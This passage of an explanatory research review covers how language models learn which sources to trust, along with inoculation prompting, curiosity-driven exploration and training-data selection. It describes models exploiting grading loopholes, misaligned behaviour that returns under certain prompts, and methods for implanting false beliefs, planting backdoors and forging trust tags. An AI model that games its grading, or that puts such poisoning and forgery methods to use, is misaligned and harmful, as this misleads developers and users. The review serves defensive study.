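2. The model then trained on definitions of new strings, without any questions. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. Both tags were meaningless at the start, so the model must have learned to distinguish them in the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and it predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training changed how much the model would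 learn from later examples.

The experiments also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the training answers. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A source that is honest 95% of the time could therefore get a model to believe its occasional lies.

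One possible explanation is that the first stage changes the side effects of each update. Learning a definition with the good tag may also move the model's answers to related questions in the right direction, while learning one with the bad tag does so less. The researchers measured the directions of these updates and found this difference before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The model may instead store definitions with each tag separately and look up only the reliable ones, but this seems less likely because, in the standard set-up, the researchers couldn't recover from the model's activations which tag a definition had carried.

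The effect also appeared in other language models and in an image classifier, and it was stronger in larger language models. But all the data were artificial, and one result remains unexplained. When the researchers asked the model directly who a string referred to, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

Later work has mostly reinterpreted or extended this result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats it as the model inferring an explanation, namely that a source's statements fit the rest of the data because the source is reliable. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on something, so models may retain information about the circumstances of their training as well as the text.

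### What web addresses do for training

Pretraining researchers have tried a more practical tag, the web address of each page. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), putting the address before the text sped up training by as much as 33%. The method removes the addresses near the end of training so the model can work without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference.

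The quality labels may have been too coarse. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared quality scores rounded to three levels with scores at least ten times finer. The finer scores helped about as much as web addresses:

| Tag before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |

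Giving the model both the address and the fine score produced no further improvement. Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tags improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, where a model trained with tags has less text from which to infer the context.

These efficiency gains are weak evidence of scepticism. Telling a model that a page comes from a conspiracy site makes the page's claims easier to predict, whether or not the model later repeats them as fact. The nine tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, not which sources a model relies on when good and bad ones disagree. The quality score in *Beyond URLs* measured educational value, and pages that scored below 3 out of 5 had already been removed from the dataset.

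In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer by testing whether models use tags to choose between competing facts. They pretrained models on news articles tagged with their web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Models with and without this training were both told the country at test time. At one billion parameters, models with the training switched correctly between two countries' answers in 7.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for models without it. At three billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. But each answer in this test is true in its own country, whereas a sceptical model would also have to reject a false answer it had learned from a source, including when the prompt doesn't mention the source.

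### Warning labels on false documents

The most direct source tag is a notice that a document is false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested such notices while studying how to give models false beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news events to the absurd idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For most claims, the belief persisted even when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false.

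The researchers then began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version of the warning, they also identified the false parts. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily noticed the warning and recognised that the documents were false. But training on them still implanted the plausible claims about as strongly as before, and the warnings weakened belief in only the most blatant falsehoods. A more conspicuous notice, that the document came from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

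More ordinary signs of credibility also had little effect. Belief was the same whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. The model had presumably already learned something about the famous institutions, so the trust that Krasheninnikov and colleagues produced with artificial tags may not carry over to realistic documents.

Telling the model to pretend did keep it from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began by listing the claims, calling them false and instructing it to act as if they were true. When they tested the model without this instruction, it did not believe the claims. A similar instruction at the top of documents, rather than conversations, reduced belief but did not fully prevent it.

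A model can recognise a falsehood and still learn it, because training rewards it for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. In standard training, the push to raise the score of the token that comes next is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a false document recommends baking cakes at 450°F, and the model gives "450" a probability of 1%. If a warning that the document is false raises this to 10%, the push falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. If an instruction to pretend the document is true raises it to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, and the model learns little from that token.

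This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false claims and should have made them easier to predict. Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes what the model learns part of something like a role, which the model drops when the instruction is gone.

The training data also gave the model no reason to disbelieve the documents with warnings. In the experiment with random tags, a model that believed text with the bad tag would get training questions wrong. Ignoring a warning label doesn't lead to such errors unless the developer adds examples that the model would get wrong if it believed the document.

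A tag can also make a model mention a claim less often without much changing whether the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues put a neutral marker before each false document and didn't train the model to predict the marker. The model then brought up the false claims less often in unrelated conversations, but still believed them when asked.

### When a tag is always right

A model can learn to rely too much on a tag that has consequences in training. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8–9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each option had a score next to it, 5 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and every training answer was correct. When the researchers moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without scores.

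The models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average with the scores removed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The score's label made little difference in training, and the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Two of the models still followed the score 97% and 100% of the time when told to ignore it.

The models' behaviour was reasonable given their training data. Suppose a learner answers a share a of questions correctly by itself, a tag marks the right option with probability p, and mistakes of both kinds are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When the learner and the tag disagree, the odds in favour of the tag are

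p(1 − a) : a(1 − p)

The learner should therefore follow the tag whenever p is greater than a. For example, a learner that is right 78% of the time should follow a tag that is right 95% of the time. A learner should always follow a tag that has never been wrong.

The experiments roughly fit this rule. On school maths questions, the models' rate of following the score reached its halfway point when the score was right about 86–94% of the time in training. Models trained with a score that was right only half the time answered 81–87% of these questions correctly without it. Jia and Wu suggest another explanation, that following the score may be easier to learn than solving the problem. Training with a perfectly reliable score also seems to have displaced the models' own skill at the maths questions, because their accuracy without the score fell to 32–41%.

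Training on scores may not be the only source of this trust. A model fine-tuned on general instructions, without scores, still followed a misplaced score 59.7% of the time.

Tags can mislead a model that has learned to defer to them if whoever places the tags stops using the same rule. An adversary doesn't have to write a convincing document, only get the tag onto it. The more reliable the tag has been, the more useful a forgery is to an adversary. The forgery doesn't have to be exact. One model that had trained on reward scores also followed misplaced star ratings 91% of the time and misplaced "Quality: High" labels 80% of the time.

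*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains models to accept whatever appears inside a special "facts" tag in the prompt. For false statements inside the tag, an internal measure of how false a statement seems to the model fell from 1.46 before training to at most 0.01 afterwards. The trained models also held on to the false claims after two rebuttals in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. They seem to have become less sceptical in general, because the same measure fell from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements outside the tag.

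Jia and Wu's test for this kind of dependence keeps the question and the correct answer fixed and changes only the tag. The tester asks each question with the tag on the right answer, on a wrong answer, and with no tag. The untagged version shows whether the model can do the task, and the version with a wrong answer tagged shows whether it will abandon a right answer because of the tag.

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to models that check claims against evidence with reliability labels. Swapping the "high" and "low" labels, without changing the evidence, altered 4–23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16–50% from a model trained for fact-checking. The proposed remedy is to train on every claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, keeping the same correct verdict. The labels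 can still affect the model's confidence and whether it searches for more evidence. This training should make forged labels less useful to an adversary, but the model loses some of the benefit of genuine labels when its sources disagree.

### Explaining the data in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses the effect seen with the instruction to pretend. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that accounts for an unwanted feature of the data, then leaves the sentence out when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

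Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a difference in log-probabilities:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Here π₀ gives the model's probabilities before training, y is the response, x is the request, C₀ is a neutral prompt and C_s is the same prompt with the extra sentence. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.1% under the neutral prompt and 90% with the extra sentence, A is the natural logarithm of 900, or 6.8. The surprise that training still has to remove falls from 6.9 to 0.1.

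An experiment with invented characters supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed sentence in the training prompts, whatever it means.

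The method can also weaken a backdoor without the developer having to identify the planted examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure examples that didn't. Without inoculation, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions whenever the trigger appeared. They largely prevented this by adding a prompt to every training example that said the model was malicious only when "an unusual token" was present. The prompt didn't have to name the trigger, but prompts that didn't mention one at all were much less effective, so the developer has to guess what kind of attack to expect.

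Inoculation makes a behaviour less likely by default but doesn't remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when there was no system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer). Using that sentence as the system prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the behaviour back.

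In effect, the inoculating sentence had become a trigger. A different sentence about well-known people worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect, so the risk depends heavily on the wording. In another experiment with GPT-4.1, training on answers the model had written itself also helped. Under the original sentence, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

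Using an invented word instead of an ordinary sentence doesn't reliably contain the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), synonyms and even negations of a "quarantine" token often brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why it is hard to list the dangerous prompts in advance. A prompt revives the behaviour when it puts the model in a similar internal state to the training prompt, and similarity in wording predicts revival less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that inoculating only part of the data can narrow the range of prompts that revive the behaviour.

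Developers already use inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models can learn to exploit flaws in how their work is graded. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that Anthropic used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it gives only partial protection in this setting. Inoculation can work very well in simple cases, such as *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when given the instruction used in training and almost never without it.

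### Tags that the model reports

A model can also produce tags itself. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to name the dataset behind each answer when a secret debug key appears in the prompt. Each training example appears in two versions, a normal one and one with the key before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The model learns from both, so ordinary users never see the tags.

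With five datasets, the models named the right one for about 96% of new test questions. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier was right about 98% of the time, but the researchers report that it and other outside methods did much worse when answers were only a single letter. The developer can also make the model refuse questions related to a dataset by putting that dataset's tag after the key, which worked almost perfectly in tests.

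If a model starts giving strange medical advice, the tag could help a developer decide which dataset to inspect first. But the tag only shows which dataset the question and answer resemble, which doesn't prove that the dataset caused the answer. It also can't be more precise than the developer's records. If those records list 250 planted documents only as part of a huge web crawl, the model can only learn to report "web crawl". The debug key is a deliberate backdoor, so the developer has to keep it secret.

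### Choices in designing a tag

The developer first has to choose who assigns the tag. It can derive the tag from the crawler's records and use a reserved token that it strips from all incoming text, so that nobody can add the tag by typing it. Shared pages are still a problem. A stranger's comment under a newspaper article has the newspaper's web address, so a model that learns to trust the newspaper may trust the comment too. Comments therefore need their own tag.

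If the tag is meant to affect what the model believes, the developer must also make the tag matter in training. One way is to add questions that the model will get wrong if it trusts the bad sources. The developer needs an independent way to learn the right answers, at least for a sample of claims. The questions should cover the bad sources' plausible falsehoods, since the warnings in *Believe It or Not* already had some effect on the absurd ones.

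A tag that is more reliable in training is more useful when it is genuine but more dangerous when someone forges it, so its reliability has to be a compromise. If a model can answer 85% of questions correctly on its own, the rule about deferring suggests that a tag that is right 80% of the time in training would influence the model's answers but usually not override them. Including some examples with wrong tags and correct answers would also push the model to keep learning the task.

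Finally, users will often ask questions without any tag. Fan and colleagues left the tags off 10% of the time during training, and other developers remove them at the end of training. Either method helps a model work without tags, but doesn't ensure that its answers will reflect which claims came from poor sources. A developer could check this by training two models on the same conflicting documents, one with tags and one without, and asking both about the disputed claims with no tag in the prompt. Training more copies with the good and bad tags swapped would show how much an adversary could gain by forging them.

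## Telling noise from error that learning can remove

A source tag shows where an example came from, but not whether a learner can learn anything from it. A learner that chooses what to study next could instead use its own prediction errors as a guide, because it has nothing left to learn from a source it already predicts perfectly. But irreducible noise also causes errors, and those remain however much the learner studies.

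Much of the research on this problem concerns agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. These rewards are often rare; an agent in a maze, for example, may receive none until it reaches the exit. Researchers therefore add an *intrinsic reward* to encourage exploration. The simplest version rewards the agent for its prediction errors.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explained how rewarding an agent for its prediction errors was supposed to work and why it fails. The agent visits places that it predicts badly, its model of the world improves there, the reward falls, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. But if part of the environment is random, the model never improves there and the reward stays high. Later researchers called this the *noisy TV problem*, after an imaginary agent that keeps watching a television showing static.

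### A coin and a learnable source

Suppose two sources each show a 0 or a 1, and a learner predicts a number from 0 to 1. One source is a fair coin. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. The other source always shows a 1, and each observation raises the learner's prediction by 0.1, starting from 0.5.

| Visit | Error on the coin | Improvement | Error on the learnable source | Improvement |
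|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | | 0.25 | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The sources look the same on the first visit. After that, a reward for error favours the coin, so a learner that follows it will watch the coin forever. A reward for improvement favours the learnable source. This reward totals 0.25, which is all the reducible error, and then stops.

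In practice, improvement is harder to measure because the learner sees single outcomes instead of averages. If it predicts 0.6 for the coin, its squared error is 0.16 after heads and 0.36 after tails. The changes in error from one flip to the next average zero. But a reward equal to the size of each change, whether up or down, would average 0.10 per flip, which is more than the learnable source ever yields.

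Schmidhuber's solution adds a second module that learns how large the model's errors usually are in each situation. The agent's reward is the change in that estimate. The method was tested in a world with 100 states, where the world's reactions to the agent were partly random. The agent's error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration. The test didn't include an agent that sought out errors, so it doesn't show how badly one would have done.

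Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions would fail too. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber describes an agent that stays in the dark, where nothing changes and every prediction is right. It would learn no more than an agent in front of white noise.

### Predicting the variance and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, keep the reward for error but subtract the part that the agent expects to be noise. For each number in the next observation, such as the brightness of a pixel, their model predicts both an average value and a variance. The reward is

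r = (1/D) × Σ [(s_j − ŝ_j)² − η × σ̂_j²]

where s_j is one of the D numbers in the observation, ŝ_j is its predicted value, σ̂_j² is its predicted variance, and η sets how much to subtract. If η is 1, the coin pays 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The model learns the variance from its own errors. For a single number, it trains to minimise

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) × log σ̂²

Predicting too little variance makes the first term large, and predicting too much makes the second term large. If λ is 1, the best variance to predict is the average squared error.

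This creates a weakness, because a model that is still learning also makes errors. If the predicted variance exactly matched the model's error on the learnable source, it would be 0.16 on the second visit and the reward would be zero there too. The method therefore works only if the predicted variance is too low in unfamiliar places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the subtraction removes only noise, and that variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which an exploring agent seeks out.

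It still worked well in their tests. In one, agents explored a grid of four or six rooms, and one action did nothing except fill about half of the agent's next view with random values. This action made an agent rewarded for error explore much less, but it hardly affected an agent that subtracted the variance.

### Traps for methods that seemed immune

An agent can walk away from a television in the corner of a room, but noise that its own actions cause follows it everywhere. Two popular methods of exploration seemed able to cope with noise:

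- *Inverse dynamics curiosity* predicts only the features of a scene that help to identify the agent's last action. Static on a distant screen isn't one of them. But if the agent's action switches the static on, the static does identify the action.
- *Random network distillation* trains one network to predict the output of another, which has random parameters that never change. The right answer for a given image is always the same, so there is no noise in what the agent has to predict. But a television with enough channels will keep showing images the agent has never seen.

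Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents playing Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Without this action, both methods had done better than variance subtraction, but agents using them got trapped once it was available. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), the published version of the paper, describes such methods as "previously thought to be immune" to randomness that the agent causes.

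Traps can also occur without anyone building them. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a getaway car drives around a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever it leaves and returns. An agent using inverse dynamics curiosity learned to leave and return repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the banks' new positions or the explosions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score went up while it explored less of the maze. With variance subtraction, the agent explored more of the maze but scored lower.

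*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes an even more ordinary trap. Its agents walk through a chain of rooms and see only what is in front of them. Turning around reveals things that the agent couldn't have predicted from its previous view. The rooms aren't random, but with such a limited view the agent can't learn to remove this error, so inverse dynamics curiosity keeps rewarding it for turning on the spot. This curiosity helped with three or four rooms, but with six it was hardly better than no curiosity.

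### Rewarding progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement and implement it with two neural networks. The agent repeats four steps:

1. The first network predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of the squared error.
2. The agent stores these errors in a queue of fixed length.
3. From time to time, the first network trains on what the agent has seen. The second network trains on the queue, and so learns how large the first network's errors were in each kind of situation before this update.
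4. The agent's reward is the error that the second network predicts for the old version, minus the actual error of the new version.

The logarithm makes this a measure of proportional improvement. A fall in error from 0.25 to 0.16 gives a reward of 0.45, and a fall from 0.16 to 0.09 gives 0.58, although the second fall is smaller in absolute terms. The average reward for predicting the coin is still zero.

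Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this reward is at least proportional to *information gain*, which measures how much the data changed the model's beliefs about its parameters. Under a further condition, the reward is zero only if the information gain is zero. They assume independent Gaussian noise and say the analysis is hard to extend beyond that. A lower limit on the reward doesn't establish that a more informative observation always gets a larger reward, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain.

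The experiments are stronger evidence. In one, the learner saw pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. With variance subtraction, this took about 400 steps, and the method temporarily favoured the random pairs before then.

In another test, agents controlled a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues added a control that froze the car and returned random observations, then measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached:

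| What the agent is rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than some of the other methods. Each method had only five runs, and the results varied too much to be sure that learning progress beat disagreement among models when there was noise. Variance subtraction did badly even without noise, so it may have suited this task poorly.

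The pattern was similar in a 3D maze. Without noise, learning progress came just behind the best method, and it came first in both noisy versions. In three Atari games where idle actions were made to produce random photographs, it lost at most 4.7% of its score. The method that did best on the ordinary version of Space Invaders lost its entire score on the noisy version.

Blad and colleagues measure progress in the model's parameters instead of its errors. Each example pushes every parameter up or down during training. Random examples push in different directions, so their pushes tend to cancel, while examples of a real pattern keep pushing the same way. The reward for an example is

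r = (1/√d) × Σ |g_i × m_i / s_i|

where g_i is the example's push on parameter i, m_i is a running average of earlier pushes, s_i puts the parameters on a common scale, and d is the number of parameters.

They tested this on four groups of photographs, in which between 0% and 75% of the labels were unpredictable. A learner that sought out error spent far too much of its training on the noisiest group, and its error, averaged over the course of training, was 23% higher than if it had picked groups at random. The new reward removed this extra error but did no better than picking at random. It did help in the six rooms, where an agent using it still reached the goal.

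Language models often run with fixed parameters, which makes it harder to use learning progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about agents built on language models, lists four ingredients of curiosity in the research tradition: a predictor that can learn, updates to it during the interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen based on that reward. An agent whose model never changes lacks the updates, unless it learns in some other way, such as by keeping notes.

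### Choosing training examples

A developer with more data than it can train on faces the same problem. In web data, a high *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, often means that an example has the wrong label or is an oddity that will rarely come up again. High loss is therefore an unreliable sign that an example is useful, even though the model has already learned the examples with low loss.

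In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 20% of the answers in a fine-tuning set belonged to other questions. Choosing the examples with the highest loss raised the share of wrong answers to 43.6% in the selected subset.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, try instead to choose the examples that would most improve the model's predictions on a separate *holdout set*. Training on each candidate and checking the result would take far too long. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, because the amount an example helps to predict the holdout set is equal to the amount the holdout set helps to predict the example. This leads to the *reducible holdout loss*:

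score = L(y | x; D_t) − L(y | x; D_ho)

The first term is the current model's loss on the example, which has input x and label y. The second is the loss of a reference model that has trained only on the holdout set. Noise is hard for both models, so it cancels. In this invented example, the loss is each model's surprise at the label (in natural logarithms), with the label's probability in brackets:

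| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 (90%) | 0.1 (90%) | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 (1%) | 4.6 (1%) | 0 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.3 (10%) | 0.2 (80%) | 2.1 |

On Clothing-1M, a set of more than a million web images, this method reached a target accuracy in 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and ended with 2% higher accuracy. The reference model can be small and inaccurate. The one used here had an accuracy of only 62%, and the researchers reused it for 200 training runs.

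Counting steps leaves out the computation needed to score the candidates. By the paper's estimate, scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If a developer scores ten examples for each one it uses, training in 18 times fewer steps takes about 4 times less computation. The developer can spread the scoring across many machines, though, so training time may fall by more than that.

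The results for language models are less impressive. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four tasks, drawing 128 candidates at each step and training on half of them:

| Examples used at each step | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| 64 with the highest loss | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| 64 with the highest reducible holdout loss | 53.7 | 68.0 |
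| 64 chosen by leave-one-out matching | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Selecting data by reducible holdout loss beat training on a random half of the data but not training on all of it. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerned training speed when data are plentiful.

*Leave-one-out matching*, which Chen and colleagues propose, needs no holdout set. It checks how far the other examples in the batch push the model in the same direction as the candidate:

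c_j = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ K_ij, summed over every i except j

Here B is the number of candidates, and K_ij is larger when examples i and j push the parameters in more similar directions. Earlier methods included K_jj, the candidate's agreement with itself, which is largest for the noisiest examples. When 20% of the answers were wrong, leave-one-out matching selected a set with only 3.6% wrong answers.

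Other recent work tries to reduce the computation these methods need or to apply them to new kinds of training. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) aims to avoid the computation of training a reference model by estimating the holdout loss through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) scores tasks for reinforcement learning by multiplying the room for improvement by the improvement so far, counting any decline as zero. The paper doesn't claim that this formula is optimal. Noise could be a problem for it, because a task graded by coin flips always has room for improvement and will seem to improve about half the time.

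A measure of potential progress can also prioritise a skill too early. *Learning What Matters* (2025) describes a method for choosing training examples for models that handle images and text. At one point the method prioritised counting, but accuracy didn't improve. The paper suggests that the model wasn't yet ready to learn it.

### Facing an adversary

None of these experiments included an adversary. The static, photographs and wrong labels came from random processes that did not depend on how the learner chose what to study. The discussion below is therefore mostly argument, and the calculations show only what the formulas imply.

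An adversary could make noise look learnable by repeating it. If it labels photographs at random but always gives the same photograph the same label, a model can reduce its error by memorising the labels, though this doesn't help it label other photographs. Blad and colleagues trained models on labels of roughly this kind to create tasks of varying difficulty. Their reward favoured whichever group the model was memorising fastest. They acknowledge that this reward can't distinguish useful learning from memorisation, but they didn't test whether someone could exploit this.

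An adversary could also change the rule whenever the learner starts to master it. Suppose the learner's error on a source falls from 0.25 to 0.09, the rule changes, and the error jumps back to 0.25. If the reward counts setbacks as negative, each cycle adds 0.16 and then subtracts it. But if the reward ignores setbacks, as the score in *Beyond Solvability* does, the source can add 0.16 to the total every cycle, forever.

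Counting setbacks doesn't help against an endless supply of new trivia. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. A learner rewarded for progress will learn to open the next red box, which Schmidhuber presents as a success because the learner avoids the noise. But someone who can keep supplying red boxes can hold the learner's attention indefinitely.

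Suppose each pattern is as easy to learn as the source that always shows a 1, which yields an average of 0.05 per lesson. The learner would then never choose a difficult subject that yields 0.01, however important it was. Reducible holdout loss should resist this better, because learning trivia doesn't improve predictions on a holdout set that contains none.

An adversary could also add noise to whatever it wanted the learner to avoid. In the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2, so the coin's reward would be 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 and the agent would avoid it. Learning progress has a similar weakness when it uses logarithms. Reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.01 normally gives a reward of 3.2, but if the adversary adds noise with a variance of 1, the error falls from 1.25 to 1.01 and the reward for the same lesson is only 0.21.

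For reducible holdout loss, the main question is where the holdout set comes from. Mindermann and colleagues require it to resemble the training data, and for Clothing-1M they took it from the training data itself. That is fine for random errors, which a reference model can't learn to predict, but a backdoor is a consistent pattern, which it can learn if the holdout set contains enough planted examples. The reference model might then give a planted answer a probability of 90% when the current model gives it 1%. That example would score 4.5, more than twice the score of the honest example in the table, and the method would train on it first.

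A holdout set that the adversary can't reach would solve this, since both models would then assign the planted answer a low probability and the score would be about zero. But a true fact that appears nowhere in the holdout set would get the same score, so the developer would lose rare facts along with the planted answers.

Leave-one-out matching has no holdout set to corrupt, but Chen and colleagues warn that near-copies of an example count as support for it. Suppose that honest examples agree with one another by 1 on average, that identical examples agree by 100, and that planted examples don't agree with honest ones at all. In a batch of 128, a single planted example would get a c_j of 0, two copies would get 0.79 each, and three would get 1.57 each, compared with about 0.98 for an honest example. Three copies per batch is about 2.3% of the data, so 250 planted documents in a large corpus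 would rarely benefit. Removing duplicates would help, unless the attacker varied the wording. The method can also filter out honest minorities, such as the uncommon viewpoints and minority dialects that Chen and colleagues mention.

### Signs that a learner is caught

Several of these signs come from the experiments, and the others follow from the arguments about adversaries:

- The learner spends more and more of its time on a source, but its average error there stays the same.
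- Its behaviour becomes repetitive while its intrinsic reward stays high, as when an agent keeps turning on the spot. A rising score doesn't rule this out, because the agent in Bank Heist scored more as it explored less.
- The same action in the same situation keeps leading to different results, and the learner gets no better at predicting them. This suggests noise, although a learner that can't see everything relevant will have the same experience.
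- Its error falls on examples it has already seen but not on new ones from the same source, which suggests memorisation.
- Its error falls on new examples too, but it gets no better at anything that matters. To check this, a developer needs a test that the source had no part in choosing.
- Its progress on a source keeps disappearing and starting again.
- The training examples it selects include a larger share of errors or near-copies than the data it selects them from. Checking a few hundred by hand would easily reveal an increase from 20% to 43.6%.
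- A second learner does at least as well on an independent test after training for the same time without the source.

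## Telling a changed world from a corrupted source

Irreducible noise pushes a learner's errors in no particular direction, but sometimes a source keeps contradicting the learner in the same way. Suppose a map app lists a pharmacy as open, and its users keep reporting that the pharmacy has closed for good. The pharmacy may have closed, or a rival may have taken over the reports, for instance by running most of the accounts that send them. The app should accept the reports in the first case and ignore them in the second, but they look the same in both.

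### Five reports and a phone call

Before any reports arrive, the app gives a 2% probability to the pharmacy having closed, 1% to a takeover of the reports, and 97% to neither. A report says "closed" with probability 0.9 if the pharmacy has closed, and also with probability 0.9 if the rival controls the reports. If neither is true, the probability is 0.05, because a few people visit on a public holiday and draw the wrong conclusion. Updating on the reports gives these probabilities:

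| "Closed" reports | Pharmacy has closed | Rival controls the reports | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| 1 | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 0.002% |

Five reports practically rule out a run of honest mistakes. But each report multiplies the probabilities of a closure and a takeover by the same 0.9, so their ratio stays at the two to one set by the priors, however many more reports arrive. A learner that had never considered a takeover would now be more than 99.99% sure that the pharmacy had closed.

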